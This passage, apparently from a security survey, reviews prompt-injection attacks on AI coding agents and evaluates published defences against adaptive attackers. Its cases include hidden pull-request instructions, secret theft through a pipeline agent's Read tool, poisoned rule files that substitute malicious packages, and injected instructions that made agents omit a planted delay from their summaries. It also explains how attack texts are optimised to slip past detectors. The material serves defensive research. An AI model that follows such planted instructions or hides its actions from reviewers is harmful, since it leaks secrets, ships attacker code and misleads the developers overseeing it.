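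Tenet Security also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those whose Sentry key accepts reports from outsiders, as it is designed to do. The attack also requires a developer there who has connected a coding agent to Sentry, asks the agent about errors and lets it run commands, so fewer organisations are presumably at real risk.

Tenet Security reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter that blocks one string and leaves the rest of the attack chain unchanged. The filter stops the version of the attack that Tenet Security used in its research, but an attacker can get round it by changing the string.

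Sentry has a reasonable excuse, because legitimate reports also come from strangers' browsers and it can't easily tell them from invented ones. It could display reports so that their contents can't imitate Sentry's own headings, but the agent would still have to read a stranger's text to fix the crash.

Forkast quotes Tenet Security as saying that agents ran the command even when detailed system prompts and skills told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet Security also claims that no security control detects the attack, since every step is authorised. This is plausible for firewalls and for software that monitors a computer for known malware, because the attack would look like a developer's agent installing a package. It is less plausible as a claim about all controls, because a sandbox without network access could have kept the package from sending anything out, whether or not it detected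 the attack.

### A pull request that uses its reviewer's permissions

In July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack on agents that review code in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects. A developer proposes a code change by opening a pull request, which includes a written description. The researchers put instructions in the description as text that a browser doesn't display. A human reviewer sees a small change with a tidy explanation, but her agent reads the raw text, including the hidden instructions.

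Underhill (2026) points out in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the agent works with the reviewer's permissions. It can therefore open any project the reviewer can, including any that the pull request's author can't. In the researchers' demonstration, the agent fetched data from such a project and leaked it. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), the instructions also told the agent to leave these steps out of its summary for the reviewer.

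This is one of the attacks on coding agents that most closely resemble Hardy's story of the compiler and the billing file. Both permissions are reasonable, since a contributor should be able to describe a change and a senior developer may well need access to several projects. The problem arises when an agent acts on the contributor's text with the developer's access.

Microsoft already had a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it as data, but it had left some of this text unmarked, which *Invisible Ink* describes as an oversight. Microsoft could mark the remaining text and strip out any that the browser would hide. Both changes would make the attack harder, but neither would reduce what the agent can open once a model has mistaken marked text for an instruction. An attacker could also still write the instruction visibly in a long description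 that the reviewer only skims.

### Agents in build pipelines

The reviewer in the Azure DevOps case was present, but many projects also run agents with nobody watching. These agents run in a build pipeline, a series of automated jobs that start when something happens in the repository, such as a new issue or pull request. The agent might sort issues or comment on proposed changes. It runs on a hosted machine that often holds credentials for the repository and a key for the model. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue, and the title alone may be enough to carry an instruction.

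Microsoft's threat-intelligence team found a way to steal such a key through Claude Code's GitHub Action, which lets developers run the agent inside GitHub's pipelines. The attacker hides an instruction in an issue, a pull request or a comment. According to HEAL Security, the instruction in Microsoft's tests was a request for a "compliance review", a phrase chosen to avoid Claude's safety filters.

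The theft then depended on a difference between two of the agent's tools. VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets* explains that the Bash tool removed secrets from the environment before running commands, but the Read tool, which opens files, had no such protection. Linux provides information about running programs as files in the `/proc` directory, which can include the environment variables where pipelines commonly store secrets. The agent could therefore get the secrets by opening one of these files with the Read tool. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 2.1.128, released on 5 May 2026.

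This kind of theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In the pipeline, the key is the private data and the issue is the untrusted content. The agent may be able to communicate with the outside just by posting a comment, since anyone can read the comments on a public project. Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent the theft. Without the issue, for example, the attacker couldn't give the agent instructions. If the agent couldn't publish or send anything, it could still read the key, but the attacker would never see it.

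Anthropic's patch removed one route to the private data. The agent still reads issues from strangers, might follow instructions in them, and keeps whatever access its job requires. If a maintainer has given it a token that can change code, an attacker can try to misuse the token through the agent without learning the token's value.

That case falls outside the trifecta, which is a rule about theft. An agent that deletes a branch or weakens a test does damage without sending anything out. The rule can also be difficult to apply, because communication takes many forms. In the 0DIN attack described earlier, a DNS lookup brought the attacker's command onto the developer's machine. A lookup can also carry a secret out if the agent puts the secret in the name it looks up. Blocking web requests may therefore not stop an agent from communicating with the outside.

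### Error messages from another team's server

The cases so far are demonstrations, most of them by companies that sell security products. In *CARI* (short for Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection), Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically what happens when an agent depends on a running program that someone else controls. Suppose one team maintains a server and another uses an agent to repair the software that connects to it. When a request fails, the agent has to read the server's error message to find out what went wrong. A malicious colleague, or an outsider who has broken into the server, can write anything in that message.

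Fu and colleagues describe the server as having diagnostic authority without action authority, meaning it may report on its own state but has no right to change files or use credentials on the other team's machines. The agent can turn the report into an action on those machines. They call this a "direct" injection because the server delivers the text itself, though it would usually be called indirect because the attacker isn't the user.

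The researchers built the same to-do-list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust, and asked an agent to diagnose a failing test. The server's error message attributed the failure to a missing set-up step and gave instructions for completing it. They tried ten such steps. Some exposed information, including SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Others changed the development environment, for example by installing a package. The last made the agent repeat the same test up to 100 times. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent completed the action; for example, a fake key had to reach the researchers' test server.

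Of 3,000 attempts, 15 for each combination of attack, language and model, 2,845 succeeded (94.8%). The programming language made almost no difference. Attacks worked 86.3% of the time on the most resistant model, GPT-5.4-mini, and 99.0% of the time on the least resistant, Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are small or older models, and Fu and colleagues ran them in a minimal harness with no approval step. The ten goals also differ greatly in seriousness. One of the less serious, collecting the machine's network address, succeeded in every attempt.

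A second experiment tested whether it matters where the agent finds the text. For three of the goals, Fu and colleagues took one malicious text per goal and placed it, unchanged, in a debugging document, a log of the failure or the server's reply. They told the agent to inspect that source, so it saw the text every time.

| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
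| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Server's reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure is the share of 45 attempts that succeeded, and the difference is too large to be chance. The experiment shows that the same words can be much more persuasive in one place than another, and that a test of a model's resistance to planted documents is a poor guide to how it will treat a live error message. It doesn't show that documents are safe to read. The attack texts that Fu and colleagues print are written as messages from a test run, which would look out of place in a document, and an attacker who planned to use a document would write something that suited it.

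Commercial harnesses did somewhat better. On the Python version, the overall attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% when GPT-5.4-mini ran in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code. No attempt to loosen file permissions or add an attacker's SSH key succeeded in either product, but theft of the user's own SSH key succeeded in 93.3% of attempts in Codex and 60.0% in Claude Code. The stolen keys only had to reach a server on the same machine, though. OpenAI describes Codex's default sandbox as having no network access, so sending a key to a real attacker might have failed.

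Part of the products' resistance depended on wording. Fu and colleagues rewrote three of the texts that the products had handled best, replacing explicit commands with a general description of the same goal. Attempts to change file permissions then succeeded 46.7% of the time in Codex and 40.0% in Claude Code, up from zero in both. This took only one round of rewriting, so an attacker who keeps revising could presumably do better.

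A live server can also adapt during a session. In one test, it waited until the agent had revealed its network address, then asked for more details of the network, and finally for credentials. All three models completed the sequence in all 15 attempts. In another test, the first agent copied the malicious instruction into a new test file, where a fresh agent found it and did the same. The chain continued through five agents, which was as far as the researchers followed it. The agents shared only the files.

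The repeated test used more tokens than any other attack. The normal task used about 6,000 tokens on average, while a successful attack with 100 repetitions used about 12 million. The research harness had no limit on the number of steps. Adding one would be an ordinary software change, and it would cap token use even if the model never detected a problem.

Fu and colleagues tested two changes to the system prompt against the other attacks. They also gave the agents legitimate requests that resembled the attacks, to measure how much useful work each change prevented. With a general warning that tool output might be misleading, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini. An explicit list of forbidden actions reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of the legitimate requests.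 With the list, neither model ever added an attacker's SSH key or, when legitimately asked, the key that the project's own deployment system needed.

In the repeated test, the list blocked every attack and no legitimate work, because real tasks hardly ever require an agent to repeat a failing step a fixed number of times. Whether an agent should add a key, however, depends on who asked for it. Fu and colleagues suggest recording which component produced a message and limiting what that message can lead the agent to do. A server's message could then explain the server's own errors but couldn't prompt changes to another team's SSH settings. They didn't build or test such a system, which would need a permission check outside the model.

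## Attacks that make the agent write the attacker's code

The permission check that Fu and colleagues suggest would not stop a message from leading the agent to write a flaw into the file the developer asked it to edit, because any sensible policy would allow that edit. The harm comes from the code itself and may occur weeks later, when the program runs on a customer's machine, outside the agent's harness.

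A guarantee about what effects an agent can have doesn't stop it from writing the attacker's code. Permission systems such as CapScope fix in advance which files an agent may change, but they don't check whether the code it writes there is harmful, and no procedure could check this correctly for every program.

### A delay that the summary leaves out

In July 2025, NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported an attack on Codex to OpenAI. In the attack, which NVIDIA describes in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the attacker controls a library used by a small Go program. The program prints a greeting, and the developer asks Codex to change the wording. Codex works in a fresh, isolated container without internet access.

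When Codex builds the program, the library's code runs too. It checks for an environment variable that marks the machine as a Codex container. If it finds one, it writes an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to insert a five-minute pause at the start of the program and to keep the pause out of its summaries and commit messages. Codex also adds a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the pause, and the pull request's summary omits it.

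The modified program that NVIDIA shows still has the old greeting, because the planted file also contained an instruction for Codex to ignore the developer's request. Anyone who ran the program would notice the wait and the old greeting. A real attacker would presumably let Codex do the requested work and choose a subtler flaw.

OpenAI asked how this attack differed from an ordinary compromised dependency. In August 2025 it concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk attackers already posed by using such a dependency and existing inference APIs, which let software query a language model. It planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the attacker must already be able to run code.

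OpenAI is right about the harm in the demonstration. The program calls the library every time it runs, so the library could have paused for five minutes by itself. It could also have edited the source file directly.

An attacker gains more from using the agent when the malicious dependency doesn't ship with the product, as with a testing tool. Malware in such a tool normally reaches only developers' machines and build servers, but code that the agent commits can reach customers. That code also stays in the project after someone discovers and removes the malicious library. The library could insert flawed code without the agent, but it would need a way to adapt the flaw to each project. Malware can query an outside model to do this, but not from a container without internet access, where Codex was the only model available. Codex also wrote the summary that a reviewer would read first.

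OpenAI could close this route with an ordinary software change, by having Codex load only rule files that were in the repository when the task began. That wouldn't protect a developer who had installed the poisoned rule file herself.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs depend on packages from public registries such as npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI, where anyone with an email address can publish. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these invented names and waits for someone to install it. The attacker puts no text into the agent's context, so this is not an injection.

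In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, about 40,000 programming questions. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open model in Churilov's test had caught up with the others.

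All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of them could therefore reach users of several companies' products, although the registries block some of these names. Attackers can also predict many of the invented names. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* quotes a finding that 58% of invented names came up more than once in ten runs.

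Few people seem to have exploited this so far. Within about six months, someone registered 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The security company Aikido believes slopsquatting is already happening but says it can't prove the attackers' intent.

A package name invented by a model can spread without an attacker. According to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026), a model apparently combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift". The name then spread to 237 GitHub repositories through AI-written skill files. An Aikido researcher registered it to keep attackers from doing so, and the package was then downloaded.

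Churilov tested models without tools. An agent that tries to install an invented package gets an error, and can then correct itself, only if nobody has registered the package's name.

### Rule files that choose the package

A slopsquatter depends on names that models happen to invent. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* presents PackHallu, a method that lets the attacker choose the name. A passage in a rule file leads the agent to replace a popular package with the attacker's. For example, the agent might use "numpy_hl" instead of numpy, a library for numerical work. The substitute runs hidden code but also offers the same functions as the original, so the program still works.

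The attacker doesn't know which agent or task the victim will use, so PackHallu improves the passage on a stand-in:

1. The attacker starts with one plain sentence asking for the substitution.
2. A language model criticises the current passage, proposes a strategy for improving it and writes several new versions.
3. The attacker inserts each version into a rule file and tries it on a sample of coding tasks. To save time, a single model writes out a whole simulated agent session in one response.
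4. The versions with the highest scores go back to step 2.

After 20 rounds, the attacker keeps the best version found at any point. The score of a passage p over T sample tasks is

score(p) = (1/T) Σ<sub>q</sub> 1[ n<sub>q</sub>(p) ≥ τ ]

where n<sub>q</sub>(p) is the number of times the malicious package's name appears in the session for task q, τ is a threshold, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The count covers the whole session, including the reasoning and tool calls, so a passage earns credit if the agent considered the package without importing it. In one configuration, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 57% when the researchers removed this feature.

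The tests covered eight agent frameworks and 13 models, with all approval steps turned off and the packages hosted on a local copy of PyPI. An attack counted only on tasks where the agent would normally import the real package.

| Test | Agent imported the malicious package | Malicious code ran |
|---|---|---|
| Same framework and model as in the optimisation | 79.3% | 67.7% |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 81–96% | 79–93% |
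| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31–59% | 31–58% |
| Data-science questions | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Refactoring of existing projects | 18.6% | 16.3% |

The top row is an average over five open models, and the ranges show how results varied across five packages. For Cursor and Claude Code, the researchers optimised the passage on another framework and model, as a real attacker would probably have to. The refactoring tasks are closest to everyday work on an existing project, but there were only 43 of them. The researchers suggest that the surrounding code dilutes the passage's effect.

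Within one framework, more capable models were more vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to such models following rule files more closely. Choosing a project's packages is also a normal use of a rule file, so an instruction to use a particular package looks less suspicious than one to upload a password.

The researchers examined 87 Claude Code sessions involving numpy. The attack succeeded in 27, including three in which the agent identified the instruction as an injection and followed it anyway. The agent refused openly in 16 sessions and quietly used numpy in 11. In the other 33, it wrote the malicious import, saw it fail because the package wasn't installed, and went back to numpy. More than half of the failed attacks therefore failed because the package was missing, and an agent more inclined to install it would have been compromised more often.

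Generic injection templates did much worse. The researchers adapted one that combines a claim that the task is finished with an instruction to ignore previous instructions, and it got the package imported in only 15.0% of cases. They attribute this to the length and structure of an agent's context. In one example, the injected text made up 139 of 13,826 tokens. The template is meant to mark a boundary between old and new instructions, but the context is already full of headings and tool definitions, so another boundary hardly stands out. PackHallu's passages read like a strict company policy on migrating from one package to another, which suits a rule file.

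The researchers also measured attention, the weights that a model gives to different parts of its input. In one test, PackHallu's passage received 0.68% of the total attention and the template received 0.24%. Attention can't fully explain why some attacks succeed, however. TAP, an older search method that writes readable instructions, received 0.32% and succeeded in 55% of cases, while a method that produces mostly meaningless strings received 0.33% and never succeeded.

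The fivefold improvement that the paper claims for PackHallu is relative to the template. Averaging TAP's results in the same way gives about 45%, so PackHallu was less than twice as effective as the strongest alternative tested.

### What checks on dependencies catch

A developer could scan a rule file before installing it. The PackHallu paper tested five injection detectors on 100 ordinary rule files and 100 poisoned ones. PromptArmor missed the fewest attacks, 20%, but raised false alarms on 34% of the ordinary files. PIShield missed 21% and raised false alarms on 11%. An ordinary rule file consists of instructions to an agent, so it looks much like an injection.

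Checking that a package exists is even less reliable, because the attacker makes sure it exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the package names they invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

An allowlist, which limits installation to approved packages, would stop PackHallu's substitution no matter what the model had been led to write. The installer has to enforce the list, and the agent must not be able to edit it. The project's own dependency list can't serve as the allowlist, since agents routinely edit it. The drawback is that someone has to approve every new package.

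NVIDIA also recommends pinning exact versions of dependencies but gives no measurements. Pinning keeps a project on a version that someone has already checked, so a later, compromised release doesn't get in automatically. It doesn't help if the first version is malicious, as in slopsquatting and PackHallu, because the agent would pin the attacker's package.

### A wrong constant that passes every test

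Neither measure applies to flaws in code that the agent writes itself. Suppose the developer of the authentication module asks for login tokens that expire. Her company's limit is 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. A poisoned rule file gives the project's usual token lifetime as 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and the agent uses that figure. The new code accepts a token when

age < L

where L is the lifetime in seconds. The project has two tests for this feature. A new token, with age 0, must work, and a year-old token, with age 31,536,000, must not. Both tests pass for every whole number L from 1 to 31,536,000. The correct value and the attacker's value are both in that range, so the tests can't tell them apart, and a thief can use a stolen token for a month.

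The agent has edited the right file and added no dependency. A reviewer will notice the problem only if she knows the company's limit and checks the number against it.

Testing that a token works at 899 seconds and fails at 900 would catch it, because 900 is the only whole-number limit that passes both tests. But whoever writes the tests has to get the limit from a source the attacker can't change, and an agent writing its own tests might take it from the same rule file. The attacker could also leave L correct and add a condition so that one username never has to log in again. Ordinary tests would probably not include that username.

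*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden conditions of this kind. The researchers rewrote real bug reports, keeping the description of the bug but adding false error traces and reproduction steps. These led the agent to fix the bug but also add a vulnerable branch that only a particular string would trigger. Depending on the agent and model, 71% to 91% of the patches that passed every test contained the planted vulnerability. The researchers' exploits worked on 10% to 73% of them, which is a lower bound because they tried only a few inputs. The models date from 2024 and 2025. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, with 750 malicious bug reports covering five types of attack.

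Chen and colleagues assume that the project merges patches automatically once the tests pass, or that the reviewer is careless, so their results don't show what a careful reviewer would catch. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reviewer, it classified 60% to 71% of cases correctly on a set where guessing would get half right. Bandit, a free security scanner for Python, might have done better. The researchers used it to identify vulnerable patches, so a project that ran it on each patch should have received a warning about the ones they counted. However, Bandit looks for known dangerous patterns, so it wouldn't flag a token lifetime of 2,592,000 seconds.

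Agents also write insecure code when nobody attacks them, so a planted flaw can easily look like an ordinary mistake. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that was supposed to stop users from injecting shell commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), the agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93.0% of 186 tasks but the security tests on only 28.5%, so on at least 64.5% of the tasks its code worked but was insecure.

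The same paper proposes FALCON, a system that attacks the functions an agent has changed and sends any successful attack back to the agent to fix. It improved security results in every reported configuration. But it could flag the 30-day token only if it had the company's 15-minute limit to check against.

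## Twelve published defences against attackers who adapt

Tests and code review can only catch a planted flaw after the agent has written it. Most published defences act earlier, and are meant either to make the model ignore planted instructions or to detect them with a second model. When their developers tested them, many of these defences stopped nearly every attack, but most of the attacks were older than the defence.

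In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences in more than 90% of cases. The team includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### How the defences are meant to work

The simplest defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses in Azure DevOps, marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything between the markers. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it.

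Other defences train the model to separate instructions from data. *StruQ* (2024) reserves special tokens to mark which part of the input is the instruction and which is the data. The model trains on examples with instructions planted in the data and learns to ignore those instructions. Ordinary software removes the reserved tokens from incoming data, so an attacker can't use them to disguise data as an instruction. *SecAlign* (2024) uses preference optimisation instead. For each input with a planted instruction, the model trains on two answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction, and learns to prefer the first.

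A detector checks the text a model receives and leaves the model itself unchanged. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained to distinguish harmless prompts from attacks, using known examples of both. Google's Model Armor is a commercial product that does the same job.

In a known-answer test, the defender tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore whatever follows, then adds the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed the model's behaviour. Data Sentinel is a version of this test that uses a model trained to be especially sensitive to injections.

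### Propose, score, select and update

Nasr and colleagues describe most successful attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes texts to plant, scores each one by running the defended system on it, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next batch. PackHallu's search for a persuasive rule-file passage follows the same pattern.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first is a gradient method, which uses the model's internal weights to calculate which token changes would make the attacker's preferred answer more likely. They consider such methods unreliable for language models and used one against only a single defence. The second is reinforcement learning, in which one language model attacks another. The attacking model has five rounds to improve a text, and it sees the target's response and a score each time. After 32 such sessions for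 each example, training adjusts the attacking model's weights towards whatever scored best.

The third attacker is an evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes variations on earlier attempts, a second model comments on the results and rates them from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. When the target has a detector, the search also receives the detector's confidence score. The search runs the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario.

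In the fourth kind of attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing attack texts. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was in place.

### Results before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, calendars, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. Each scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text where a stranger's text would appear, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary software then checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the agent sent a forbidden email.

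The researchers used 80 scenarios and left out the banking ones. They first tried a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, then their own search. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
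| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed attack succeeded against Llama without this training in 35% of scenarios, and the search succeeded in all of them.

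The two attack columns count success differently. The fixed attack uses one template, while the search succeeds in a scenario if any of up to 800 attempts works, so the gap between them reflects both better texts and more tries. The search result is a fair measure of the danger from an attacker who can rehearse, which anyone can do by subscribing to the same coding agent as the victim. It overstates the danger from someone who has to succeed on the first attempt.

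The other four defences needed different tests. The reinforcement-learning attacker made StruQ models print a chosen phrase in every case. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to pass the secret-key test and switch the model to a different classification task. It passed every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to obtain forbidden content. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

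The successful texts show why these defences failed. Against prompt sandwiching, the search found texts that presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the agent treats the malicious action as part of carrying out that request. The texts that got past detectors often looked like dull company procedures, with no sign of trying to override anyone's instructions. The planted test fixture described earlier, with its notice about a new signing key, works in the same way.

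People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because hundreds could try each scenario, while the search ran only once. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data. The attack could not have succeeded against these defences in most of the study's scenarios. The results therefore apply only to defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an injection.

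### MELON and its proof

One of the twelve defences, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), came with a proof. It relies on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request. MELON runs the model a second time with the same tool output, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs propose similar tool calls, the user's request probably didn't cause them, and MELON stops the agent. It also stores calls from earlier second runs for comparison, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting on the attacker's.

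MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also stopped 9 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard such requests as real security risks. But a developer who asks an agent to follow a README's set-up steps makes the same kind of request, so MELON would probably stop a lot of normal programming work.

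The proof is about an extended version with n different neutral requests. Each produces a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the detector raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ<sub>V</sub> be the expected score for a malicious action. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value, and it gives

P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2n(μ<sub>V</sub> − θ)²), if μ<sub>V</sub> > θ

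A matching bound covers false alarms, provided that the expected score for harmless actions is below θ. In the paper's example, μ<sub>V</sub> is 0.7, θ is 0.5 and n is 100. The bound is then exp(−8), or about 0.00034. (The paper gives 0.00018, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

The proof assumes that μ<sub>V</sub> is greater than θ, but the attacker can lower μ<sub>V</sub> because the planted text also affects what the model does in the second run. If the text makes the model act only when it is working on the user's real task, the second run proposes nothing similar, and the expected score might fall to 0.3. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of catching the attack, rather than missing it, to 0.00034. Adding more neutral requests would make a miss even more likely, because averaging removes only random error.

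Nasr and colleagues' search for texts that would get past MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B, without any information about the defence. When they added details of the defence, the search soon found instructions that told the model to ignore them if it was summarising a file, and the success rate rose to 95%.

This attack targeted the ordinary version of MELON, which Zhu and colleagues used in their main experiments. The extended version might resist a text that mentions only summaries. But another successful text named the user's actual task as the condition and gave a harmless alternative for every other task. That approach should work whatever the neutral requests are. An attacker would have to guess the task, which isn't hard when the text is in the output of a failing test, because whoever reads it is probably trying to fix the test.

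### What training adds

Before Nasr and colleagues' work, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the trained defences were weaker than they had seemed. It points out that the original tests of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on one injected request, to print a fixed phrase. Jia, Shao and colleagues retested both defences on a range of tasks, using small models based on Llama 3, and scored the attacks from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the attacker's task. The ranges below cover two benchmarks.

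| Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 0.46–0.52 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Gradient method | 1.00 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.24–0.72 |
| Gradient method adapted to the defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46–0.88 |

To get past the filter that removes reserved tokens, the attacker looks for ordinary tokens that the model represents internally in almost the same way as reserved ones. These tokens aren't on the filter's list, so the attacker can use them to structure the planted text as if it were a separate instruction. Jia and colleagues ran the gradient attacks on only 50 examples from one benchmark and 25 from the other, so the scores are rough.

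*StruQ* had already acknowledged that defending against automated attacks needed more work. In its own tests, an automated search succeeded 9% of the time against one protected model and 36% against another. *SecAlign* reported cutting the success rate of such attacks to less than a quarter of StruQ's. Jia and colleagues also found SecAlign stronger than StruQ, but the improvement was smaller on one of their benchmarks.

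In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya and colleagues report that a standard gradient attack on StruQ succeeded about 60% of the time. They then designed an attack around the model's architecture. Narisetty and colleagues report that this attack succeeded up to 85–95% of the time against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, on prompts that weren't used to develop it. Gradient attacks need the model's weights, so an attacker can't run them directly on a closed commercial model.

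Jia and colleagues also measured how the defences affected ordinary use. On a set of ordinary language tasks, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. PromptGuard caught every handwritten attack, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 84% to 89% of clean text. In later results from Nasr and colleagues, however, PromptGuard barely reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed but stopped hardly any attacks.

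### Why static benchmarks overstated security

AgentDojo's fixed attacks were public before most of these defences existed, so a developer could train on similar examples or adjust a defence until those attacks failed. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 78 papers and found that developers across the field tested their defences mainly on fixed, handwritten templates, even though 14 of the 37 papers about attacks generated them by automated optimisation.

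A fixed attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without any protection, so a useless filter would have appeared to stop every attack. The adaptive search succeeded against the same unprotected model in 75% of scenarios. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model changes its approach after each response. Its first attempts succeeded 0–1% of the time.

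The choice of tasks also affects how well a defence scores. Wang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks specify the whole task in the user's prompt, so an agent can succeed without letting outside text influence its decisions. A defence that discards or isolates such text then appears to reduce the agent's performance only slightly. The reduction would be far larger in programming, where the agent has to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around tasks in which the agent has to rely on what it finds along the way. None of the eight defences they tested on it was secure, useful and fast at once.

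AgentDojo is only partly the cause of these problems, since researchers can add their own attacks to it, and Nasr and colleagues ran their search inside it. But it has no programming tasks, so its success rates don't directly measure how often a coding agent would be hijacked.

### Automated attacks on stronger models

Adaptive attacks don't work equally well on every model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted two automated jailbreaking methods to agents and tested them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. One was GCG, the gradient method that Jia and colleagues used. The other was TAP, the older search method from the PackHallu comparison. TAP uses one language model to write attacks and another to score them.

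Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time. The paper also reports that 30% of scenarios had at least one success in four attempts. Four attempts at 5% each could produce at least one success in at most 20% of scenarios, so the two figures must come from different counts.

Attack texts that Hofer and colleagues had optimised on small open models did not work on GPT-5. This suggests that an attacker has to practise on the commercial model itself, and can't use the cheapest method, which would be to develop a text at home on a free model and then use it on a commercial agent. The commercial model's maker could notice the practice, though anyone with an account can try.

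The attack texts did transfer well between tasks. Those optimised on a range of tasks worked at least as well as those optimised for a single task, and also worked on tasks outside the range. An attacker who can't predict the victim's task, such as the one in PackHallu, benefits more from this transfer than from a perfect attack on one request.

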